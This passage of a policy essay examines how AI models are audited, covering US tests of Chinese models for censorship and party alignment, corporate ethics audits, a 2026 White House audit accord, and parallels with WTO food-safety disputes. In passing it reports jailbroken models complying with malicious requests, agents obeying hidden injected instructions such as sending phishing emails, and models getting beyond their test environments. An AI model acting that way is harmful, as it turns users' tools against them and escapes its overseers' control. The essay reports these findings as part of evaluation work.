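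CAISI built some of its benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. An American agency chose which statements to count as the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, regardless of who drafted the individual test items. Two months before the DeepSeek results came out, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo on a similar effort, in which the State and Commerce Departments asked Chinese models standard questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line.

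The first version had 190 questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3 percent. With so few questions, chance could explain the gap in English but probably not the one in Chinese.

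NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, reports that this model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Kimi's Chinese score can't be compared directly with that of DeepSeek's V3.1, which was about half as high, because CAISI had since added questions and talking points. The score is the percentage of listed talking points that a model repeats, so it rises or falls depending on whether models repeat the added ones often or seldom. On the longer list, Kimi's Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, another DeepSeek model and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

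### Counting refusals and errors

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University measured censorship by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model the whole set in up to 100 separate conversations.

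Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule matched human judgement more than 90 percent of the time. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 3 percent. The two groups differed less clearly in accuracy. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models, but the rate for two other Chinese models was about 8 percent.

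Pan and Xu made three comparisons to check whether Chinese models differ from foreign ones because their makers obeyed the government or for other reasons, such as different training text. If training text were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than the model's origin, but it mattered less. If Chinese developers simply had fewer resources, their models should also have done worse on the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap there was much smaller. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one that predated China's 2023 rules on generative AI. This last comparison rests on a single model, which came out of a university, so its makers may have had other reasons for being more open.

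Pan and Xu acknowledge that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals. Training text clearly has some effect on models' answers, even for models that China doesn't regulate. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on 64,000 examples scripted by the Chinese state. The model called China an autocracy before this training and democratic afterwards. The researchers also asked American models the same political questions in two languages. Claude Sonnet, which no Chinese regulator had approved, was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in its Chinese answer 68.8 percent of the time.

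### Whether the score measures censorship

Censorship is a construct, so testers have to choose indicators for it, and the two teams chose different ones. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach adapted checks from the social sciences for judging such choices in computing. They argued that many disputes about whether an algorithm is fair are really disputes about what fairness means, and that developers settle that meaning without discussion when they pick a measure. They divided construct validity into seven aspects, and CAISI's score has problems with several of them.

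One is content validity, which depends on whether a test covers everything it is meant to measure and nothing else. CAISI's chart presents higher scores as "more censored", but the scores measure agreement with CCP talking points, which is different from withholding information. "CCP alignment" is a more accurate name. Unless the grader made an exception for refusals, a model that refused every question would score zero, the same as one that answered every question candidly. BaiChuan might therefore look less censored on this scale than a model that answered everything and occasionally used an official phrase.

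Another is discriminant validity, which a measure lacks if it also picks up things it shouldn't. Party officials often point out that China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and the World Bank agrees. If the list of narratives included that claim, a model would lose marks for a true statement. CAISI described the narratives in its DeepSeek evaluation as inaccurate and misleading, which would exclude true claims, but it described those in the Kimi evaluation only as talking points.

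The score does better on convergent validity, meaning agreement with other measures of the same thing. CAISI used different questions and methods from Pan and Xu, and both teams found a clear difference between Chinese and American models. Neither team's choice of questions is therefore likely to have produced the difference.

Jacobs and Wallach also include consequential validity, which concerns how people use a measurement and whether they should. When CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has an interest in the result because it answers to Lutnick, who wants to sell American AI. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it gives a Chinese official an easy reason to dismiss them and makes independent work like Pan and Xu's more valuable.

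### Passing one government's test and failing another's

These tests show that Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and that some of their answers are false. A Chinese official could accept those findings. But the tests also rest on the assumptions that a model ought to discuss these subjects, that some facts about them are essential, and that the party's account is misleading. The Chinese government could reject the last assumption even if it is correct. China's regulator requires models to avoid inciting people against the socialist system, so it could read a refusal rate of 36 percent as evidence that DeepSeek follows the law.

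Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, is one of the people Pan and Xu asked about. The table shows how four possible answers would probably fare under each test:

| Answer to "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" | China's filing test | CAISI's alignment score | Pan and Xu's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declines to answer | Acceptable | Agrees with no talking points | Refusal |
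| A criminal whom a Chinese court convicted of subversion | Acceptable | Agrees with a talking point | Inaccurate if it omits the key facts |
| A Nobel laureate whom China jailed for seeking an end to one-party rule | Unacceptable | Agrees with no talking points | Accurate |
| A Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons | Unclear | Agrees with no talking points | Completely inaccurate |

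The second answer would pass in Beijing and fail in Washington for the same reason, and the third would do the reverse. A developer who wanted to sell one model in both countries could not satisfy both governments by making it more accurate. Even the second answer contains no false statement, because a court did convict Liu of inciting subversion. It is misleading because it treats the verdict as legitimate and leaves out what he had done, and a reader needs a view about political freedom to see that as a fault.

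Refusing is the only one of the four answers that scores well on both governments' tests, at least if CAISI counts only agreement. A developer who trained a model to satisfy both might therefore produce one that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all, which would serve users in both countries badly.

### Defects that both sides can recognise

Unlike the others, the fourth answer would embarrass the Chinese government as well, and one of the Chinese models actually gave it to Pan and Xu. China's 2023 rules require developers to make their models more accurate and reliable, so an auditor could criticise the answer without appealing to any American value. Auditors are usually more likely to persuade a foreign government if they test a model against standards that the government has already accepted.

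Wrongful refusals are another example. China's standard allows a model to refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong is nearby. Chinese officials probably don't want models to refuse questions about the country's tourist sites.

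CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, looked for such side effects systematically by asking four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia and then discussed the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On politically sensitive topics, about a third of Kimi's answers and a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's drifted into party messaging. For the ten worst topics, the average rate across the four models rose from 24 percent in English to 59 percent in Mandarin. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at roughly 14 percent in both languages, so a model can apparently meet China's rules without changing the subject so often.

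Someone who admires the Communist Party could still agree that the answer to a question about Australia should be about Australia. This measure therefore depends less on political assumptions than CAISI's score does, though the grader, an American model called Claude, still had to recognise party rhetoric. The percentages are rough because the researcher asked each question only once and reached the models through an intermediary that may have altered their instructions.

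Security is even less contentious, because no government wants its own companies' agents to steal passwords for attackers. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey hidden malicious instructions, such as sending phishing emails.

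A later evaluation shows how a tester can narrow a dispute over facts. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, to rule out an error in running the model, and that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the outcome. The disagreement came mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek could object to that choice, or to CAISI's decision to weight five fields equally, but both sides can see exactly where they differ. The evaluation included no CCP alignment score, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's newer models repeat the party's narratives more or less often.

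### Auditing a company against its principles

Auditors can also examine the organisation that builds or uses AI. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi developed one version, the ethics-based audit, in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021). It is a structured process for checking whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant moral principles. Unlike a legal audit, it can cover conduct that the law allows. Auditors may review a system's code, the reasoning behind its decisions or the effects of its outputs. Mökander and Floridi want them to do this throughout the system's life instead of once before release.

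They present this as a way to help organisations keep their promises and think about ethics, not to calculate the right answer. In a longer article the same year with Jessica Morley and Mariarosaria Taddeo, they listed the method's limits, including that people define principles such as fairness and justice in incompatible ways, and that principles can conflict even when clearly defined. An auditor can show that principles conflict but can't decide which should prevail.

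Suppose a drug company uses AI to choose 100 patients for a trial and has promised to choose them fairly. One ethnic group makes up 20 percent of the population but 50 percent of the people with the disease. The group should get 20 places if fairness means matching the population, or 50 if it means matching the people who have the disease. An auditor can find out that the company gave the group 35 places and that two departments were using different definitions of fairness. The company didn't intend this and will probably want to correct it, but the audit doesn't determine whether the correct number is 20 or 50.

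For *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi also spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an audit. The company had already committed itself to principles for using AI, including fairness, accountability and transparency. Most earlier work on the subject had concentrated on finding the right metrics.

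AstraZeneca's main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large company. Its divisions worked independently, so it struggled to apply the same standards in all of them. It had to decide which systems the audit covered, which was hard because many kinds of statistical software could count as AI. Managers had to explain the new requirements to staff and persuade them to change how they worked. The company also found it hard to measure whether any of this improved the outcomes.

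The last difficulty limits what anyone can conclude from the case. There was no similar company without an audit to compare AstraZeneca with, and the study describes how the company organised itself more than how its AI affected patients. AstraZeneca had also volunteered, and it funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. Even so, a company that wanted to look good is unlikely to have invented these problems. They suggest that disagreement about values may not be what stops a typical audit from working, at least when a single company has chosen the principles. The same may not be true when two governments hold different principles.

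### Whether audits hide value choices

Some critics think that audits do harm by making political decisions look technical. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust their judgement, because following a rule protects them from the charge of bias. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," he wrote. CAISI's score of 26 percent fits this description fairly well. Somebody had to decide which opinions to put on the list, but the score looks like a reading from an instrument.

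Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can seldom inspect everything an organisation does, so they tend to check its systems of control instead. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors want to see. An audit can then reassure the public without revealing much about the activity that worried them. An AI developer, for example, might pass because it held monthly risk meetings and kept good minutes, even if the meetings never stopped a dangerous release.

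Defenders of auditing reply that the value choices would exist anyway, and that declaring the criteria exposes them. When a regulator calls a model "unsafe", critics can dispute specific choices only if it publishes the questions, the grading rules and the threshold. In the hypothetical audit of three countries, Country B could strike out 12 flagged answers only because it could see them. Pan and Xu published all 145 prompts and their data, so a critic who thinks Human Rights Watch is a biased source can remove its questions and count again.

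New York City has tested this reply on a larger scale. Since July 2023 it has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, relative to the group it selects most often. The law sets no passing score, so readers can judge the figures themselves. People can still argue about the choice of measure, as they did over COMPAS, but they know which measure was used.

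Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so the researchers could not tell whether the others were breaking it or had concluded that it did not apply. Making audit criteria public achieves little if companies can decide for themselves whether to be audited.

Publishing everything can also spoil a test. If developers know the questions, they can train their models on them, which is one reason CAISI keeps some of its benchmarks private. But keeping a benchmark private makes it harder for outsiders to criticise. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the grading rules and a sample of the questions, and by letting an outsider whom both sides trust inspect the rest. The United States and China may struggle to find an outsider they both trust.

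### The White House Accord

The United States is about to try outside audits of its largest AI developers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

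1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

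The two-page accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each will also have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

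This timetable lets a company hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the audit. Each company also writes its own standards, so two companies whose models behave identically could get opposite verdicts. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to work out common standards, which would help, but they have no deadline for agreeing on them.

The scope is also uncertain. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, while the White House's December statement describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety". These could lead to different verdicts, because a company's controls might work as designed and still miss a danger they weren't designed to catch, which is Power's criticism of auditing in general. The accord also mostly covers dangers that few people would dispute and leaves out the more divisive harms, so an auditor who kept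 to it could approve a model that discriminated against job applicants.

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord's largest gap is that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (*Schellman CEO*, opinion article, 2026). A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, adds that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

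Schellman sells this kind of audit, so stricter rules on who may do the work could bring it business. But the conflict of interest that Desai describes is real, and financial auditors face it too. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. An auditor who reports bad news about an AI developer would also risk losing a client, and the accord has only six.

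### An audit standards board

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers the auditors of listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects them and can punish them. The law also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They argue that simply writing more audit standards could do harm, because companies faced with many inconsistent standards could ignore them or choose the easiest. A permanent board could decide which standards apply and revise them as the technology changes. It would also cover the whole development process, not just the finished product.

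Events since then have strengthened both parts of the argument. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys plans for outside assessment from American states, Congress, the executive branch and industry, any of which could end up with its own rules. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A standard fixed in early 2026 would have predated disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got beyond their test environments.

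A board could fill most of the gaps that Desai identifies. It could define independence, require auditors to state what they did not examine, and stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It might also become a cartel of established auditors, or set requirements so expensive that only the largest developers could meet them. Desai raises the second danger and suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

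Deciding how strict the limits should be is a separate task from regulating auditors. In American finance, the oversight board regulates how auditors work, and a separate body writes the accounting rules they check companies against. An AI board that only regulated auditors could make audits more trustworthy without deciding which political answers are misleading or how many failures are tolerable. Manheim and colleagues want audits to include ethical questions and involve the people affected, so their board would also have to set some of the standards. Its members would be making value choices for everyone, and it would matter a great deal who appointed them.

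Even a board that avoided those choices would need other governments to recognise its authority. The American accounting board spent more than a decade trying to inspect auditors in China whose clients sold shares in New York. Beijing objected to foreign inspectors on its territory and to the loss of information it considered sensitive. How to audit a company was not the main disagreement. Beijing agreed to let the inspectors in only in August 2022, after Congress had passed a law under which the Chinese companies could be removed from American stock exchanges.

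## Food safety disputes as a test of science-based standards

Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have been able to challenge one another's food safety rules before its panels, which take scientific advice and issue rulings. These disputes are the longest-running test of whether countries that share an assessment of a risk come to agree on whether to accept it.

### Free to choose the limit, obliged to assess the risk

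The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement) covers measures against contaminated food, pests and animal diseases. It separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Each member may choose its own "appropriate level of protection", which a note in the agreement equates with the "acceptable level of risk". But its measures to reach that level must be based on a risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence, and must not restrict trade more than necessary. When the evidence is insufficient, a member may adopt a provisional measure if it seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

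Suppose researchers estimate that a food additive causes one extra cancer per million people. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that tolerates one extra cancer per 100,000 people can allow the additive, and a country that tolerates only one per ten million can ban it. The rules don't allow a country to ban it only because voters dislike it.

Members can avoid doing their own assessment by adopting an international standard, because the agreement presumes that a measure conforming to one is lawful. International food standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 1963. Codex standards are formally only recommendations, but the presumption gives them legal weight, so governments have more reason to fight over them.

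### The European ban on hormones in beef

American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Union banned the practice in the 1980s and later stopped importing meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996, and in January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, ruled on six hormones.

Much of the ruling favoured Europe. The judges called a member's choice of its own level of protection "an important right". They held that a risk assessment need not quantify the risk and may rest on a minority view among qualified scientists. The panel had wanted the assessment to exclude the danger that farmers would misuse hormones, because it considered this a matter of policy rather than science. The judges disagreed, because the risk to be assessed is the one in "human societies as they actually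 exist".

Europe still lost, because its evidence did not support a ban. The studies it cited either found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly or dealt with hormones and cancer in general, not with residues in meat. One of the panel's experts, George Lucier, did estimate that of every 110,000 breast cancers among a million women, one would come from eating treated meat. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cancers in an EU of 371 million people, though the estimate concerned only women, so about half that number is more accurate. They set the estimate aside because Lucier had not studied the residues. They did not say that the risk he estimated was too small to justify a ban. They also found that Europe had never properly assessed the danger of misuse.

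The European Commission welcomed the ruling as a victory for consumers, according to CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*. The EU kept its ban, and the United States and Canada imposed trade sanctions in July 1999. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* puts these at US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million. The EU commissioned more research and in 2003 made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol, and provisional for the other five. A second round of litigation ended in 2008 without a clear winner. The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* reports that the Appellate Body threw out both a finding against the new ban and a finding against the continued sanctions.

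In 2009 the EU agreed to admit a duty-free quota of high-quality beef, initially 20,000 tonnes a year, if it came from cattle not treated with the hormones, and the United States began to lift its sanctions. Canada reached a similar deal in 2011. Neither side accepted the other's view of the hormones. Auditing helped make the settlement work because American inspectors certify that the exported beef comes from untreated cattle.

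### Ractopamine and a majority of two

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Codex takes advice on such drugs from JECFA, a joint FAO and WHO expert committee. In 2004, JECFA set an acceptable daily intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight. It started from a study of six healthy men, in whom a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram had no effect on the heart, then divided that dose by 50 as a safety margin and rounded down. JECFA proposed maximum residue limits for meat that would keep a heavy meat-eater's intake at about half the acceptable level.

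The European Food Safety Authority objected in 2009 that six volunteers were too few to support an acceptable intake. It and JECFA disagreed about how much evidence is enough, which is the problem of inductive risk. According to the report of Codex's 2011 session, which the University of Reading reproduces, JECFA replied that the European authority had reviewed the published evaluation without consulting the raw data.

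The same report sets out both sides' arguments. Supporters of the limits pointed out that JECFA had examined ractopamine three times and warned that further delay would undermine scientific advice. The American delegation added that no government would have to let its own farmers use the drug. China, where people eat pigs' lungs, had found residues there and wanted them assessed. JECFA answered that people eat lung in place of other meat, so higher residues in lung did not suggest a danger. Other opponents argued that farmers should not give drugs to healthy animals just to make them grow, and that Codex should consider consumers' concerns.

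JECFA's answer about lungs might have changed China's position if lungs were the real objection. China said it could consider the limits once a relevant risk assessment was complete. The EU had less flexibility. A paper from the American Institute in Taiwan (2012) argued that European law already prohibited such drugs, so the EU's delegates could hardly support a standard that contradicted that law.

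Codex normally decides by consensus, but 11 members held informal talks for a year without reaching one. In July 2012, members voted 92 to 41 to use a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to proceed to a decision, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). The WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* records seven abstentions in the final vote.

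Each country has one vote at Codex, so in 2011 the EU cast 27, one for each member state, while China had one. China's delegation pointed out that China and the EU together produced 70 percent of the world's pork and ate more than 70 percent of it. If votes had been weighted by pork production or consumption, the limits would have failed easily, but JECFA's estimate would have been the same.

The vote changed few minds, and the EU, China and Russia still ban ractopamine. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) repeated that there were too few data to set any limit. In a January 2020 trade agreement, China promised the United States to carry out a risk assessment, but more than five years later it had not done so, according to NPPC (2025), the American pork producers' association. NPPC (2026) reports that China still requires imported American pork to test negative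 for the drug. The association wants to sell more pork to China, but its claim about the missing assessment is easy to check. China's failure to carry out the assessment suggests that the lungs were not its only concern.

Food Safety News' *Selling pork with ractopamine was supposed to be easier* (2021) reports that more than 160 countries ban ractopamine. That figure probably includes many countries that have simply never approved it, since 69 governments voted for the limits.

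Taiwan accepted residues of the drug in beef in 2012, which the Taipei Times (2018) attributes to American pressure, and in pork from January 2021. It also began requiring labels that show where pork comes from, and local governments made importers test for the drug. The change in the law therefore did more to settle the dispute between the two governments than the one among Taiwan's people.

### What counts as an "other legitimate factor"

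Principles that Codex adopted in 1995 gave consumers' concerns a place in the ractopamine debate. They require Codex to base its standards on sound scientific analysis and to consider, "where appropriate", other legitimate factors relevant to consumers' health and fair practices in trade. If members agree on how much health protection is needed but disagree about other considerations, those who object may decline to accept a standard without blocking it.

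In 2001 Codex added criteria for considering factors other than science. These factors must not affect the scientific basis of the risk analysis or create unjustified barriers to trade, and a worldwide standard can reflect only those that members can accept worldwide. The last condition excludes most disputed factors. Europe's objection to growth promoters, for example, doesn't qualify because not every country shares it. A defender of the criteria can reply that a worldwide standard should not impose one region's preferences on the rest.

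Because national rules that follow Codex standards are presumed to comply with WTO law, an importing country that gets animal welfare or consumer opinion into a standard can restrict trade on those grounds with much less fear of a WTO case. Otherwise, it needs a scientific argument for the same restriction. Importing countries therefore tend to want a longer list of legitimate factors than exporting countries do.

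The dispute has held up some standards for decades. In 2012, Codex discussed limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. The limits had been waiting for final adoption since 1995. USDA's report says that opponents cited the health and welfare of the cows and possible antibiotic resistance. The United States and its allies answered that these concerns were outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety questions remained.

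At the same session, the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to evaluate zilpaterol, another growth promoter. They argued that an evaluation would waste time and money because the EU would block consensus on adoption anyway. The United States objected that nobody should judge a substance before its assessment. Both sides had a point, since the EU was frank that no measurement would change its position, and an assessment could still help undecided countries.

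JECFA evaluated zilpaterol, and Codex voted in November 2023 to adopt residue limits for it (FAO, 2023). Shortly before the decision, Britain proposed a footnote under which countries would trade in meat from treated animals only by mutual agreement. Leprêtre, in a law firm's account of the session, reports that China supported the proposal, but that FAO's and WHO's lawyers had generally advised against footnotes about how members adopted a standard. The footnote would have let countries agree on the residue limits while openly disagreeing about using the drug.

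### Genetically modified crops

The United States, Canada and Argentina brought another case against the EU in 2003. The EU had a procedure for approving genetically modified crops but had approved none since 1998, and several member states had banned crops the EU had approved earlier. The WTO panel's report, *European Communities – Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), is more than 1,000 pages long.

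The panel found that the EU applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this caused "undue delay" in completing approvals. It also found that nine bans by six member states were not based on risk assessments. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed those crops and had not found the dangers the national governments alleged. The governments could not justify their bans as provisional, because the panel considered the existing evidence sufficient for a risk assessment.

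The panel said it was not deciding whether genetically modified foods are safe, or whether they are "like" conventional ones. A finding that they were alike would have limited Europe's freedom to treat them differently. The panel also left intact the EU's right to require approval before sale. The complainants won a ruling that Europe had been too slow, but the question that most divided the public stayed open. The EU did not appeal. It resumed approvals, but its governments remained split over nearly every one, and European farmers still grow very little genetically modified food.

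### Disputes that evidence helped to end

These three cases are famous because they went badly, but Codex adopts most of its standards with little controversy. Food Compliance International's *New food safety standards* (2022) reports 476 new pesticide limits from a single session, and Codex adopted more than 270 at the session that split over ractopamine. These numbers overstate the agreement somewhat, because the EU often records reservations about pesticide limits it considers too loose, but they still show that countries can usually agree on a limit based on a shared assessment.

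Litigation has sometimes narrowed disputes as well. To keep out fire blight, a disease of fruit trees, Japan accepted American apples only from orchards that inspectors checked three times a year and that had a 500-metre buffer zone. The United States argued that mature, healthy apples do not carry the disease. The scientists who advised the WTO panel agreed, and Japan lost in 2003. It revised its rules only slightly, lost again in June 2005, and dropped the buffer zone and most of the other requirements two months later.

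Japan may have changed its rules more because of the threat of sanctions than because of the science. But Europe kept its ban on hormones through a decade of actual sanctions. One difference is that Japan and the United States both wanted to keep fire blight out of Japan, and disagreed only about whether apples could bring it in. Once the experts had answered that question, Japan had no other public reason for its rules. In Europe, consumers who disliked hormones in principle still had a reason to support the ban.

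### Restraining protectionism or hiding values

Supporters of science-based rules think that without them governments would use safety as a pretext for protecting farmers. Australia banned fresh Canadian salmon for years to keep out fish diseases, yet it allowed imports of herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that this was a disguised restriction on trade. This inconsistency is hard to explain as a difference in values, and only a comparison of the risks could have exposed it. Victor, in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, describes the SPS Agreement as giving countries "wide latitude" to depart from international standards, on conditions that include a scientific risk assessment and no discrimination. On that view, a government that is sincere about safety can comply with the rules without much difficulty.

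The protectionist explanation fits the hormone case less well. The ban applied to European farmers too, and the Appellate Body cited Europeans' deep anxieties about hormones when it overturned the panel's finding that the ban was a disguised trade barrier.

Critics answer that the rules force sincere governments to argue about the wrong thing. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, compares how countries regulate risk. *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), which she wrote with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen, found that American agencies published formal, often numerical assessments and defended them in court, whereas officials in Britain, France and West Germany relied more on private negotiation with experts and industry. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany and called each country's way of testing public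 claims its "civic epistemology". Americans tend to trust numbers that have withstood public challenge, the British to trust experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans to trust committees that represent all the relevant interests.

If Jasanoff is right, "sufficient scientific evidence" can mean different things in different countries, and a trade panel that applies one meaning takes a side. Jasanoff and four other scholars made this argument in an unsolicited brief to the panel on genetically modified crops. The panel accepted the brief but did not find it necessary to take it into account.

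Brendan Gillespie, Dave Eva and Ron Johnston reported in 1979 that American and British authorities had looked at much the same animal tests of two pesticides, aldrin and dieldrin. The Americans concluded that the chemicals caused cancer and banned most uses, while the British concluded that they did not and allowed them. The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules on health and the environment were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, and that Europe's were stricter afterwards. That reversal is a reason not to explain such differences by deep national culture, since scandals and changes of government can alter a country's tolerance for risk within a decade or two.

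The SPS Agreement exposes a government that claims a safety concern it doesn't have, but it also gives a government whose voters object to a farming practice a strong reason to look for a health risk. Other parts of WTO law leave more room for moral objections. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the EU could ban seal products to protect public morals, because Europeans considered the hunts cruel, and the EU did not have to show that the products were dangerous. The Appellate Body did find fault with the ban's exceptions.

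The EU has tried a similar approach to genetically modified crops within its own borders. Since 2015 its member states have been able to forbid farmers to grow a crop that the EU's scientists consider safe, on grounds such as farm policy, land use or social and economic effects. More than half of them quickly did so for all or part of their territory, without having to dispute the science. The Commission also proposed letting member states restrict the use of imported crops in food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected this, partly because its members doubted the plan was compatible with WTO rules.

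## How AI standards bodies handle questions of value

The European committee that writes standards for AI has to turn legal phrases such as "acceptable" risk into requirements that companies can follow. Codex had a number to vote on, but there is no agreed number for harms like discrimination. The committee's drafts show who makes a value choice when neither the legislature nor the committee does.

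### From the law to the company's own limit

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", a phrase that doesn't specify who judges it. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance, but the Act doesn't supply any thresholds. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has to set a limit for discrimination without being told what it should be.

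The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards for the detail of its requirements. The European Commission requests these standards from private standards organisations, reviews the results and, if satisfied, cites them in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a provider who follows a cited standard complies with the requirements it covers. Providers can choose not to follow a standard, but they then have to show compliance another way, so most will probably prefer to follow it.

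For this requirement, the law leaves the limit on acceptable risk to a standard that is still a draft. The May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management*, comes from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC). It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It makes the provider's management responsible for the policy for setting these criteria. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only "informative", meaning it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

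ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, also doesn't specify acceptable risk levels. Device makers have set their own for years, partly because no single limit would suit both a thermometer and a heart valve. But the patient who bears the risks of a heart valve also gets its benefits, whereas a hiring tool mostly benefits the employer while applicants bear the risk. An independent body also checks riskier medical devices before sale, while the AI Act lets providers check their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including hiring.

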